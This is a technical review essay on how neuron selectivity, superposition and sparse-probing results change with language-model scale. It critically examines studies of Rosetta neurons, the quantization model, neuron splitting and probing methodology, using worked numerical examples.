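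For example, when β = 2, κ = 1 and τ = 3, the budget equation simplifies to N = (r₀ − 1)², and features qualify up to rank r₀/2.

| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Rank at which isolation reaches zero | 101 | 1,001 |
| Rosetta neurons | 50 | 500 |
| Share of all neurons | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Average score of features with a Rosetta neuron | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Isolation of other features, per remaining neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

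A model with a hundred times as many neurons has ten times as many Rosetta neurons, and they are on average ten times cleaner. The remaining neurons become ten times less clean. In general, the average score of features with Rosetta neurons grows as N^(1 − 1/β), and the isolation per remaining neuron shrinks at the same rate.

### How much the derivation explains

The observed exponents do little to confirm this theory. Nobody has measured β for the features of a language model, so Dravid and colleagues cannot predict the exponent and compare it with the data. Exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between 1.4 and 2, but any exponent between 0 and 1 would have implied some acceptable β. The sublinear growth also follows directly from assuming that β is greater than 1. If β were less than 1, the same budget equation would make r₀, and therefore the number of Rosetta neurons, grow in proportion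 to N.

Dravid and colleagues also simulated two artificial networks, giving them the predicted isolation scores and applying the matching procedure. The number of matches grew at the predicted rate for values of β from 1.5 to 3. This is evidence that mutual matching can count well-isolated features, but it can't show that real networks distribute isolation this way, because they built that distribution into the activations. They acknowledge that they have not derived the behaviour from gradient descent, the process that trains a network.

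The prediction that the two populations diverge is a better test, since nothing in the fitted exponents guarantees it.

### Measuring selectivity through the vocabulary

Dravid and colleagues tested the prediction in language models by measuring how narrowly each neuron's output promotes or suppresses particular tokens. A language model predicts the next token by comparing the final residual stream with the unembedding vector of each token in its vocabulary. Comparing a neuron's output weights with the same vectors shows which tokens the neuron directly makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used this approach to find a neuron in GPT-2 medium that promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.

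For each neuron, the calculation gives one cosine similarity x per token. The selectivity score is the excess kurtosis of these values, which measures how much of their variation comes from a few extreme ones:

excess kurtosis = mean[(x − x̄)⁴] / σ⁴ − 3

A normal distribution scores 0. If a neuron promotes a fraction p of the vocabulary equally and has no effect on the rest, the score is 1/[p(1 − p)] − 6. This gives about 495 for a neuron that promotes 0.2% of tokens and about 5 for one that promotes 10%.

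In Pythia, the average excess kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while the average for other neurons fell and stayed near zero. In OPT and Qwen2.5, Rosetta neurons also scored higher in larger models, and other neurons stayed near zero. These results support the predicted divergence, but excess kurtosis measures how narrow a neuron's effect is, not whether the words it promotes are related in meaning. A neuron that promotes 50 years and 50 colour words would score the same as one that promotes 100 years. Rising scores could therefore mean that Rosetta neurons in larger models represent narrower features, not that each represents its feature more purely.

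Low scores are also ambiguous. A neuron that detects French and passes this information to later layers may not promote any particular words itself, so it could score near zero even if it responds only to French. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with a clear effect on specific tokens become common only after about the middle of the network. An average near zero therefore shows that most non-Rosetta neurons do not directly promote a small set of tokens, but it does not show that they are polysemantic.

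Evidence from image models partly fills this gap because it concerns what neurons respond to. Dravid and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most strongly activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. In OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of image models, the share of Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic rose with model size, while the share of other neurons judged monosemantic fell. GPT-5.4 was a reasonably reliable judge. When predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

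### The shift towards code and mathematics

If larger models can isolate less important features, their Rosetta neurons should include more specialised ones. Dravid and colleagues tested this by collecting the 20 passages that most strongly activated each Rosetta neuron in Pythia and sorting them into five types of document. They scored each type by dividing its share of these passages by its share of all the text. For example, mathematics makes up 3.2% of the tokens, so it would score 2 if it supplied 6.4% of the top passages.

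As the models grew, code and mathematics became more common among the top passages, relative to their frequency, while general prose and conversation became less common. Random samples of 1,000 non-Rosetta neurons showed no such shift. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so the shift did not come from training the larger ones on more code. The same shift appeared in Qwen2.5. It also fits the probing study, which found that larger Pythia models represented some features, including programming languages, more sparsely. Some of these neurons are very specific. For example, Dravid and colleagues used one in Pythia 6.9B to pick out JavaScript from a mixture of programming languages.

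The categories are crude, however. All the code comes from GitHub, and all the mathematics comes from one problem set, DM Mathematics. Scientific papers from ArXiv count as formal text even when they are full of equations. The trend for "mathematics" may therefore reflect the format of the DM Mathematics problems more than mathematical content.

Rarity alone does not predict which types of text gain, either. Conversation makes up only 4.2% of the text, almost as little as mathematics, but its score fell. This is compatible with the theory because importance depends on more than frequency. But without an independent measure of importance, the opposite result would have been compatible too.

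### Whether models rely on recurring neurons

A neuron could recur in many models and still contribute little to their predictions. Researchers have tested this by ablation, but only in small models. Dravid and colleagues tested 2,672 neurons in Pythia 160M, about 7% of the total, and Nandan and colleagues ablated universal neurons in several copies of GPT-2 small. Neither experiment can show whether recurring neurons become more or less important as models grow.

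In GPT-2 small, ablating all the universal neurons raised the loss and substantially changed the model's predictions, and the effect was by far the largest in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that ablating all the other neurons, about 94% of the total, had very little effect. This is hard to believe, because Szatkowski and colleagues found that only about half the neurons in the billion-parameter models they tested could be removed on each token without much harm. Universal neurons may well matter more than average, but the contrast in GPT-2 small is probably exaggerated.

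### Whether matching favours selective neurons anyway

Matching is likely to pick out selective neurons at any model size because, according to the theory itself, a neuron dominated by one common feature is easier to match than one with an arbitrary mixture. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons fired less often than others in the same layer. Their inputs were usually negative with occasional large positive values, as expected of neurons that respond to a specific feature. Most universal neurons in the later layers also had a clear effect on particular tokens.

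A gap in selectivity between Rosetta neurons and the rest is therefore evidence for polarisation only if it widens as models grow, and selection could also cause part of that widening. Rosetta neurons make up 17% of Pythia 14M but only 5% of Pythia 410M. If matching favours selective neurons, the smaller share it picks in the larger model will be more selective on average, even if neurons in general are not.

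This effect alone could raise the average selectivity of the matched neurons by more than 40%. If selectivity follows the same exponential distribution in both models, with a mean of 1, and matching picks exactly the most selective neurons, then the average selectivity of the top fraction f is 1 + ln(1/f). That average is 2.8 for the top 17% and 4.0 for the top 5%.

But selection alone would also raise the average selectivity of the remaining neurons, from 0.64 to 0.84 in this example, because more neurons that are fairly selective go unmatched in the larger model. In Pythia, the average for non-Rosetta neurons fell instead, and in the image models the share of non-Rosetta neurons judged monosemantic also fell. This is the best evidence that the polarisation is real, although the Pythia average was already close to zero before it fell. The method also avoids the most direct kind of circularity,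 because it matches neurons on their activations but measures selectivity on their output weights.

A stronger test would compare groups that make up the same share of neurons at every model size, such as the 5% whose matches are most strongly correlated. If the average selectivity of that group still rose with size, the rise could not be explained by the group becoming more exclusive. Researchers could also plot the selectivity of all neurons at each size, matched or not, and see whether the distribution spreads out.

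### More selective neurons, but a smaller share of the total

If polarisation is real, it explains why studies of the same model family can seem to contradict each other. Pythia 410M has 95,232 more neurons than Pythia 14M but only 4,661 more Rosetta neurons, roughly one for every twenty neurons added. Random samples like those Wang and colleagues drew will therefore contain a smaller share of selective neurons in the larger model, even though ten times as many Rosetta neurons are available to a sparse probe.

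Averages over all neurons can hide the change. In the theory, total isolation is proportional to the number of neurons, so the average per neuron is the same at every size. In the worked example, the average is about 1 in both networks, even though the large network's Rosetta neurons are far cleaner and its other neurons are far less isolated. A score with an upper limit, such as the statistic Wang and colleagues used, would fall as models grow, because a few neurons near the maximum cannot offset the decline in all the others.

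Rosetta neurons are an imperfect proxy for selective neurons. A neuron that responds to a single feature will not match any neuron in another model that spreads that feature over several neurons, and a neuron that responds to two features can have a match if both models combine them. Dravid and colleagues consider their measures of monosemanticity suitable for comparing populations of neurons but not for determining what a single neuron represents. They also note that models may share attention heads, circuits or directions that do not correspond to individual neurons.

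The trend may not hold for every training method either. DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, showed no consistent increase in Rosetta neurons with size. Its developers added a constraint that keeps its internal representations similar to those from earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this changed how features are arranged among neurons.

The theory also conflicts with part of the probing evidence. It implies that, for a fixed list of features, a larger model isolates each one at least as well as a smaller model does. But in the Pythia study, the best single neuron for some features became a worse detector as the models grew. The theory cannot represent the possibility that these features split into narrower ones, because its list of features only gets longer.

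## Why different kinds of features change differently with scale

As the Pythia models grew, programming languages and facts about people became sparser, parts of speech and word pairs hardly changed, and a few simple properties of the text became more spread out. Researchers have proposed four mechanisms that could produce these differences. All of them could operate in the same model, but they make different predictions:

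| Mechanism | Sparser with size | Unchanged | More spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models learn rarer features | Rare features | Common features | None |
| Larger models forget less between encounters | Rare or complex features | Common features | None |
| Neurons split | Narrow features | Features without useful subtypes | Broad features |
| Some features share neurons more cheaply | Graded features | Mutually exclusive yes-or-no features | None |

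### Common features first, rare features later

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that models learn in discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a single fact or a skill such as continuing a numbered list. They assume that a model either has a quantum or lacks it, that models learn the most useful quanta first, and that usefulness follows a power law. The quantum of rank k helps to predict a fraction p_k of tokens:

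p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

The zeta function ζ only makes the fractions add up to 1. If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with N parameters has room for the first N/C of them. The loss from the missing quanta then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). Average performance therefore improves smoothly with size, even though each quantum is either learned completely or not at all.

Michaud and colleagues measured an α of about 0.083 in Pythia. For a worked example, suppose that a quantum takes 1,000 parameters, that recognising verbs has rank 10, and that knowing the occupation of one obscure singer has rank 100,000. (The ranks and the 1,000 are invented.)

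| | Recognising verbs | The singer's occupation |
|---|---|---|
| How often it helps | 1 token in 150 | 1 token in 3.3 million |
| Model size needed | 10,000 parameters | 100 million parameters |
| Pythia 70M (19 million parameters without embeddings) | Learned | Not learned |
| Pythia 6.9B (6.4 billion without embeddings) | Learned | Learned |

Each missing fact matters little by itself, but there are very many of them. In this example, the small model lacks the relevant quantum on about 42% of tokens and the large model on about 26%.

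The theory covers whether a model learns a feature, but not how many neurons it uses to represent it. Gurnee and colleagues address this by suggesting that common features already have their final form in small models, while many rarer ones get their own neuron only in larger models. This account gives no reason for a feature to become spread across more neurons as models grow.

Recognizing a common property can also depend on rare facts. "Is a singer" is a common property, but a model can apply it to a surname only if it has learned about that particular person. A larger model has learned about more people, so its best singer neuron can achieve a higher F1 even if the smaller model's neuron is just as selective for the singers that model has learned about.

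Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Small networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and for each subtask there was a fairly definite network size below which networks failed to learn it. This shows that the mechanism can work on data designed to suit it.

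The evidence from Pythia is weaker. Average loss followed a power law across six models, but the seventh and largest did not fit it. Loss on individual tokens sometimes dropped abruptly at one model size, but more often it fell gradually over several. Michaud and colleagues explain the gradual cases by supposing that several quanta help with the same token. This makes the theory hard to refute, because it fits both abrupt and gradual improvement. They acknowledge that a smooth process might explain the results more simply, and that some abrupt drops could be noise, since they had only one training run per size.

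They also tried to identify individual quanta. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those whose loss had similar gradients, on the assumption that similar gradients indicate a shared mechanism. Many of the groups made sense, including one for continuing numerical sequences. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, compared with the −1.08 that the theory predicts. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and consider the two slopes consistent. But the predicted slope is −(1 + α), so the measured α is 0.24, nearly three times the expected 0.083, and with an uncertainty of 0.2 it could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44.

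Later theoretical work supports some parts of the model and revises others. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model accurately predicts the effect of parameter count but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from more basic assumptions about the data, but suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel. If so, the best neuron for a rare feature should improve steadily with network size instead of appearing above a threshold, but seven models are too few to distinguish a steep rise from a jump.

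### Forgetting between encounters

Limited capacity does not explain why a small model can't learn a rare feature by training for longer. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on what happens between the model's encounters with the feature.

They started with a network that has to solve many regression tasks using one shared layer of N units. Each task has its own set of features, some of which matter more than others. Huang and colleagues proved that the best layer keeps the N features with the highest utility:

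utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature within the task

Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and the features in each task have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. Multiplying strength by the task's share of the data gives the common task's top five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04. The rare task's most important feature has a utility of 0.05, which ranks fifth overall. A layer with four units therefore uses all of them for the common task, even though the fourth feature contributes little, and learns nothing about the rare task. A layer with five units also learns the rare task's most important feature. A complex task, which has many features of similar strength, needs a wider layer for the same reason.

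During training, a batch with rare examples pushes the narrow layer towards the rare feature. The following batches contain only common examples and push it back, because the layer can still improve on the common task. Huang and colleagues call this an update-and-forget loop. In a wide layer, the common tasks are already almost solved, so their gradients are weak and the small gain on the rare task survives until the next batch with rare examples. Huang and colleagues proved that the size of these gradients is at most proportional to the square root of the unsolved part of the common tasks.

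To test retention separately from frequency, researchers withheld a rare task for a number of steps and then presented all the missed examples in one batch, keeping the total number of examples the same. Narrow networks learned the task briefly after each batch and then forgot it, while wide networks built up their learning from batch to batch. Longer gaps between batches harmed networks of every width, but harmed narrow ones much more.

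Huang and colleagues then trained real language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, using the OLMo design and up to 210 billion tokens of text. All but the smallest had 16 layers, so the models differed mostly in width. Into the ordinary text they inserted examples of two invented tasks built from 100 arbitrary tokens. In one, the model had to learn a hidden ordering of the tokens and say which of two came first. The other was modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. The frequency of these examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

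Only the larger models learned the rare versions. They also did well on pairs of tokens they had not seen in training, so they had learned the rule and not just the examples. Spacing mattered here too, as inserting 100 examples every 100 batches gave a higher loss than inserting one in every batch.

The gradients support the explanation less clearly. Huang and colleagues picked out the neurons in the first feed-forward layer that mattered most for the ordering task, then compared the update that would improve the task with the update that ordinary text produced. The cosine similarity averaged 0.10 in the 20-million-parameter model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero in the 1-billion-parameter model, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbs these neurons much less in the larger model. But a positive similarity means that, on average, ordinary text pushed the small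 model slightly towards the task. The measurement shows that the two kinds of update overlap in the small model, but the experiments on spacing are better evidence of forgetting.

This is the best available evidence that size determines whether a model learns a rare feature, because the researchers controlled the feature's frequency. It does not show that the feature then occupies few neurons. The researchers found the hidden ordering along a single direction of the residual stream, which has no privileged axes. They measured modular addition by counting the wave-like components in the model, and larger models had more of them. By that measure, a larger model learns a richer representation of the task, which might take more neurons to read.

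The results also imply that a feature's rarity depends on the training data. Two models of the same size could therefore have dedicated neurons for different features if one was trained on much more code. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a task may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model.

### When one neuron becomes several

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea of neuron splitting in *Softmax Linear Units*. They trained models with up to 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, using an activation function designed to make neurons easier to interpret. The function leaves activity on a single neuron almost unchanged but shrinks activity spread over several. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) stays roughly the same, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the network to put each feature on its own neuron.

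In several cases, one neuron in a small model seemed to correspond to several in a larger one. For example, a smaller model had a neuron for hexadecimal numbers, while a larger one had neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for German words that also exist in English was replaced in a larger model by neurons for single words, such as the German "die". This pattern was noted but not investigated in detail.

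In Gurnee and colleagues' example of text in capitals, splitting the feature makes sense because different text follows an abbreviation, a constant in Python code and a shouted word. The word after a shouted word is probably in capitals too, but the word after an abbreviation probably isn't. A small model gains most from one neuron that covers all three, while a larger model has the capacity to distinguish them.

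Suppose that half of all tokens in capitals are abbreviations, 30% are constants and 20% are shouting, and that every neuron detects its feature perfectly. These are the F1 scores that a probe would achieve:

| Feature | Small model, best neuron | Large model, best neuron | Large model, best two | Large model, best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any text in capitals | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
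| Abbreviation in capitals | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant in capitals | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shouting | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same change makes the broad feature three times as spread out and each narrow feature sparser. A researcher could conclude that sparsity has risen or fallen, depending on which labels the dataset has. The large model's neurons are also more selective than the small model's, even though the probe for capitals gets worse.

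A feature that needs several neurons might instead be in superposition. Gurnee and colleagues describe a way to tell the two apart, using athletes as an example. If "is an athlete" has split into neurons for different sports, each athlete activates only one of them. If the feature is in superposition, the same group of neurons fires together for every athlete. (A third possibility is composition: "living female soccer player" might activate a neuron for each of its three parts, which also fire together.)

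Precision and recall can also help show whether a feature has split. A neuron for one narrow subtype has high precision for the broad feature but low recall, because it is right whenever it fires but misses the other subtypes. A neuron in superposition tends to have high recall and low precision, as all the neurons for compound words in Pythia did. If features split as models grow, the best neuron for capitals should lose recall and keep its precision. Gurnee and colleagues computed both quantities for their probes but report only F1 across sizes, so they could check this without training new models.

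It is unclear how common splitting is in ordinary models, because the original examples come from models whose activation function favours single-neuron features. Elhage and colleagues found an all-capitals neuron in a one-layer model of this kind, but they do not report what replaced it in larger ones. Another of their results fits poorly with widespread splitting. Human evaluators looked at the passages that most strongly activated each neuron and found a plausible meaning for about 60% of neurons in the specially designed models with up to 40 layers, but for only 42% in the 64-layer model. Splitting alone should have made the neurons easier to describe, since a split feature such as "the character 3 in a hexadecimal number" is a simple concept. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts. The result is imprecise because the evaluators examined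 only 60 neurons per model, and Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

### Which features can share neurons cheaply

Besides rarity and breadth, a feature's tolerance for superposition matters. Gurnee and colleagues argue that some features tolerate it much better than others because overlap causes two different problems.

Suppose that features A and B have directions of length 1 whose dot product is 0.5. To read A, the model takes the dot product of the activations with A's direction. The result is 1 if only A is present, 0.5 if only B is present, and 1.5 if both are. Gurnee and colleagues call the 0.5 that B produces when A is absent alternating interference. The model can remove it by subtracting 0.5, applying ReLU and doubling the result, which gives 1 for A alone and 0 for B alone. But when both features are present,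 the same calculation gives 2, as if A were there at double strength. This simultaneous interference is harder to remove, because the nonlinearity would have to level out high values as well as cut off low ones.

If features A and B never occur together, as with word pairs, they can't interfere with each other by being active at the same time. Rare, independent features do occur together, but rarely. If A and B each appear on 1% of tokens, exactly one is present on 1.98% of tokens and both on 0.01%. Halving their frequency halves the benefit of representing them but cuts simultaneous interference to a quarter, so superposition becomes more favorable as features become rarer.

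If A is a graded feature that can take any strength from 0 to 1, a reading of 0.5 could mean that A is half present or that B is fully present, and no threshold can separate the two cases.

Results from toy models, which are very small networks trained on artificial features, are consistent with this argument. In Gurnee and colleagues' summary, a network with continuous features tended to fit no more than five into two dimensions, with considerable interference. Another network, trained to memorise yes-or-no items, fitted in many more with little loss of performance. The memorised items were also mutually exclusive, which may explain part of the difference. When continuous features differed greatly in importance, the toy networks gave each of the most important ones its own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues consider it less clear that important yes-or-no features should have their own neurons.

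They use this reasoning to explain why they found single neurons for French but not for "social security". To detect the phrase, a neuron only has to combine the current token with the previous one, and the answer is definite. Detecting French means adding up many small clues, so a model may treat it as a probability, even though a person would consider it a yes-or-no question. Knowing the language also helps the model predict nearly every token in the passage, which makes a dedicated neuron worthwhile.

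However, a passage is rarely in both French and Greek, just as a file is rarely in both Python and Go. This mutual exclusivity favours superposition for languages, while gradedness and importance favour dedicated neurons. Without a way to weigh these properties against each other, the theory could have explained either result.

This account also describes only which features share neurons at a given model size, so predicting a trend with scale requires another assumption. If extra neurons go first to the features that are represented poorly when they share neurons, graded features should become sparser while word pairs stay in superposition. The flat results for compound words fit that prediction, but they also fit the simpler explanation that even the smallest models had already learned those compounds.

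### Less overlap in wider models

A larger model could also keep the same features in superposition with less interference. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a toy model that compresses n features into m dimensions and then reconstructs them. They varied the amount of superposition by adjusting weight decay, a term in training that normally shrinks the weights. With weak superposition, the model represents only the most frequent features, while with strong superposition it represents all of them in overlapping directions.

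In the strong case, the average squared overlap between well-represented features was about 1/m in a model with m dimensions, close to the geometric minimum for a large number of directions. Roughly m²/2 features can be arranged this way. Of 1,000 features, about 50 fit in a model with 10 dimensions, 800 fit with 40, and all of them fit with 45 or more. Frequent features got the well-separated directions, and the rarer ones that did not fit overlapped more. Widening the model therefore reduces interference a little for common features and more sharply for rare features that move into the well-separated group.

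Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and measured the overlap between the vectors used to predict the tokens. They found the same relationship in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models. The residual stream widens from 512 dimensions in Pythia 70M to 4,096 in Pythia 6.9B, so the predicted squared overlap falls eightfold and the typical overlap falls from about 0.044 to 0.016.

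These measurements show that larger models can improve without escaping superposition, but they do not show that features need fewer neurons. Overlap, like decorrelation, does not depend on whether features line up with neurons, so two features could become almost perpendicular while each remained spread over every coordinate. Liu and colleagues also measured vectors in the residual stream, not in a feed-forward layer. Their result therefore differs from the capacity model of Dravid and colleagues, which concerns how cleanly single neurons isolate features.

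### Neurons for who and when

In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that respond to two semantic roles, the agent of a sentence (whoever performs the action) and expressions of time such as "yesterday". They ablated each group and measured how well the model could still answer questions about that role. The table shows the change in F1 in percentage points, so a negative number means that ablating the neurons made the model's answers worse.

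| Model | Agent neurons removed | Time neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| Own model, 0.4M | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 3.2M | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Own model, 19M | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Own model, 57M | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2, 124M | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| GPT-2, 355M | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia 70M | −8.3 | Not reported |
| Pythia 160M | −1.5 | Not reported |
| Pythia 410M | +0.5 | −1.2 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons go from useful to harmful as models grow, while time neurons matter at every size. The first four rows are poor evidence for this, partly because each comes from a single run. The scores for time are also all multiples of about 2.44 points, which is what a test with 41 questions would produce. If so, each change in the time column of those rows amounts to one or two answers.

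The GPT-2 and Pythia results are more reliable because they average five runs and because removing random neurons had almost no effect. The procedure also differed, since Griffiths and Musolesi retrained their own models after the ablation but not GPT-2 or Pythia. In both families, removing the agent neurons had a large effect in the smallest model and almost none in the largest. The researchers selected at most 20 neurons per layer. If they reached that limit in both Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, the ablated share of neurons fell only from 1% to 0.5%, so dilution alone would not explain why the effect disappeared.

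Time neurons behaved differently. In GPT-2, they had no clear effect in the smaller model (−0.5, with a spread of 0.7) but a larger effect in the bigger one (−3.9, with a spread of 1.6). They seem to become useful only with scale, rather than playing the constant role the summary suggests.

Agents are more common than expressions of time in the test data (21% of questions compared with 8%). One possible explanation is that the rarer role was still gaining dedicated neurons while the more common one had already split or gained backups. Griffiths and Musolesi did not test this, and two roles are too few to establish a pattern. As with the French neuron, redundancy could also explain why ablation has less effect in a larger model.

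They also ablated whole attention and feed-forward layers, and interpreted the results as a shift from concentrated to distributed processing. The number of layers that accounted for 80% of the total effect on agents rose from 2.3 to 7.3 between their smallest and largest models, and from 11.3 to 21.3 in GPT-2. But the larger models have more layers. As a share of all layers, the number fell from 58% to 46% in their own models and from 47% to 44% in GPT-2, so each larger model was slightly more concentrated relative to its size.

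### Explanations that came after the curves

Gurnee and colleagues proposed order of learning and neuron splitting to explain curves they had already measured. Together, these explanations can account for almost any result. If a feature becomes sparser, larger models have learned it; if it stays the same, small models had already learned it; and if it becomes more spread out, its neuron has split. Testing order of learning would require an independent measure of each feature's frequency. Researchers could count how often each feature occurs in the Pile, predict the order in which dedicated neurons should appear, and compare that order with the probing results.

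Researchers have tested some of these mechanisms much more than others. Huang and colleagues manipulated frequency and size directly, and Liu and colleagues measured overlap in four families of models, but neither group counted neurons per feature. The evidence that features can share neurons with little interference comes from toy models and the compound-word neurons in Pythia. It shows that such sharing happens, but not how it changes with size. Splitting has the least support, although it is the only one of the four mechanisms that predicts a feature will become more spread out.

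Inserting invented tasks could test all four at once. Researchers could add artificial features to the training text, varying how common they are, whether they are mutually exclusive or overlap, and whether they have subtypes that predict different next words. They could then train models of several sizes, with several random seeds each, and run sparse probes on the feed-forward neurons. If splitting is real, only the features with subtypes should need more neurons in the larger models. If suitability for superposition matters separately from frequency, mutually exclusive features should stay spread across neurons at sizes where equally common overlapping features have their own neurons.

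## How probing choices can create or hide a trend

The same activations can show a feature becoming sparser or less sparse as models grow, depending on whether a researcher measures the number of neurons that represent it or their fraction of the layer. Suppose a feature takes one neuron in a 2,048-neuron layer of Pythia 70M and four in a 16,384-neuron layer of Pythia 6.9B. It has become less sparse by count but sparser by fraction, because its share of the layer has fallen from 0.049% to 0.024%.

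Someone who wants to examine or switch off every neuron involved in a feature needs the count. The fraction of the layer's neurons involved determines how many such features the layer could hold without overlap. Gurnee and colleagues compared models at the same count, k. Matching them by fraction would mean comparing a one-neuron probe in the 70M model with an eight-neuron probe in the 6.9B model. Across their selection methods, going from one neuron to eight raised the average F1 by 0.06 to 0.09, so the larger model's score would rise by about that much from the change of measure alone.

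### A larger pool of candidates

The best single neuron in Pythia 6.9B is chosen from 43 times as many neurons as the best one in Pythia 70M, so it would probably be better even if the neurons in both models were equally good on average.

An invented example illustrates the size of this effect. For each neuron, take the gap between its average activation on French and on other text, measured in standard deviations of its activation. Suppose that in both models these gaps follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, so most neurons carry almost no information about French. A probe can use a gap in either direction, and the largest gap is typically about 2.0 in the small model and 2.4 in the large one. With equal numbers of French and other examples, this gives an F1 of 0.84 in the small model and 0.89 in the large one.

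Testing on held-out examples does not remove this advantage. It does catch neurons that separated the training examples by luck, which is a serious risk with half a million candidates. But the gap of 2.4 is real, and the neuron would keep its F1 of 0.89 on any amount of new text. The larger model does contain a better detector of French, but that doesn't mean training has concentrated French in fewer neurons.

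To control for the size of the neuron pool, a researcher could draw six layers of Pythia 6.9B at random, draw 2,048 neurons from each, find the best neuron for each feature, and repeat this many times. If the larger model still does better, pool size cannot be the reason. If its advantage disappears, the result is ambiguous, because each draw includes any particular neuron only about one time in 43. If the model had a single perfect neuron for French, most draws would miss it.

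Comparing against a random basis avoids that problem. The researcher replaces the neurons in each layer with an equal number of random mixtures of them and picks the best mixture in the same way. In the invented example, if the neurons vary independently, the mixtures have the same spread of gaps as the neurons, so their best score also rises from 0.84 to 0.89. Only a widening difference between the best neuron and the best mixture is evidence that larger models align features more closely with neurons. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces this comparison to a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, who found individual neurons no more interpretable than random combinations.

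Across model sizes, Gurnee and colleagues used a weaker baseline, a probe trained on k random mixtures without choosing among them, so only the neurons benefited from the growing pool. In one experiment, on compound words, Gurnee and colleagues did choose the best mixtures from a full-sized set, but only in Pythia 1B.

Their initial filter could also distort the comparison. It kept 1,024 neurons per layer at every size, which is half of a layer in Pythia 70M and a sixteenth of one in Pythia 6.9B. Neurons that are useful only in combination are more likely to be missing from the larger model's list, so its scores at large k may be too low. That would flatten its curve and make it look as if a few neurons held all the information.

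### Choosing the best layer

For each feature, Gurnee and colleagues reported the highest held-out F1 of any layer. This means they chose the layer using the same examples on which they scored it, so the reported F1 is partly luck. Suppose all layers were equally good and each score had a random error of 0.01. The highest score would be about 0.013 too high with 6 layers and 0.021 too high with 32. This bias of 0.008 in favour of the deeper model is too small to explain a large trend, but it could create a slight one.

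The remedy is to choose layers and neurons without looking at the test examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this when probing the units of sparse autoencoders, by selecting units separately within each training fold. It also removed duplicate texts and resampled the test examples to get 95% intervals.

Even with separate data, a deeper model has more layers to probe. Researchers could compare models at matched depths, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, but they might miss the layer where a feature is clearest.

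### Thresholds, ceilings and averages

Shabalin and Piotrowski set out to compare neurons with transcoders, but we can also use their results to compare model sizes within three families. The table shows the average AUC over 113 tasks for probes on 1, 4 and 16 neurons. The last column shows the gain from 1 to 16 neurons as a share of the largest possible gain, which is 1 minus the one-neuron AUC.

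| Model | 1 neuron | 4 neurons | 16 neurons | Gain, 1 to 16 | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 0.837 | 0.866 | 0.886 | 0.049 | 30% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.045 | 33% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.921 | 0.045 | 36% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.902 | 0.047 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | 0.899 | 0.919 | 0.042 | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.861 | 0.888 | 0.906 | 0.045 | 32% |
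| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.883 | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.042 | 36% |

Probes on the best single neuron score higher in larger models in every family, as they did for some features in Pythia, but 16-neuron probes improve almost as much. Between Qwen 3 1.7B and 8B, the one-neuron score rises by 0.039 and the 16-neuron score by 0.035. Most of the improvement therefore comes from features becoming easier to read in general, and very little from features becoming more concentrated in one neuron.

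Whether that small remainder counts as greater sparsity depends on the scale. In absolute terms, the extra 15 neurons add slightly less in the larger models, which suggests that those models are sparser. As a share of the remaining shortfall, the extra neurons add more, which suggests the opposite. Scores close to 1 have little room to rise, so equal gains do not mean the same thing at different heights. (The scores also have the best-layer problem, since Shabalin and Piotrowski chose each task's layer by its test AUC, and most of the larger models have more layers.)

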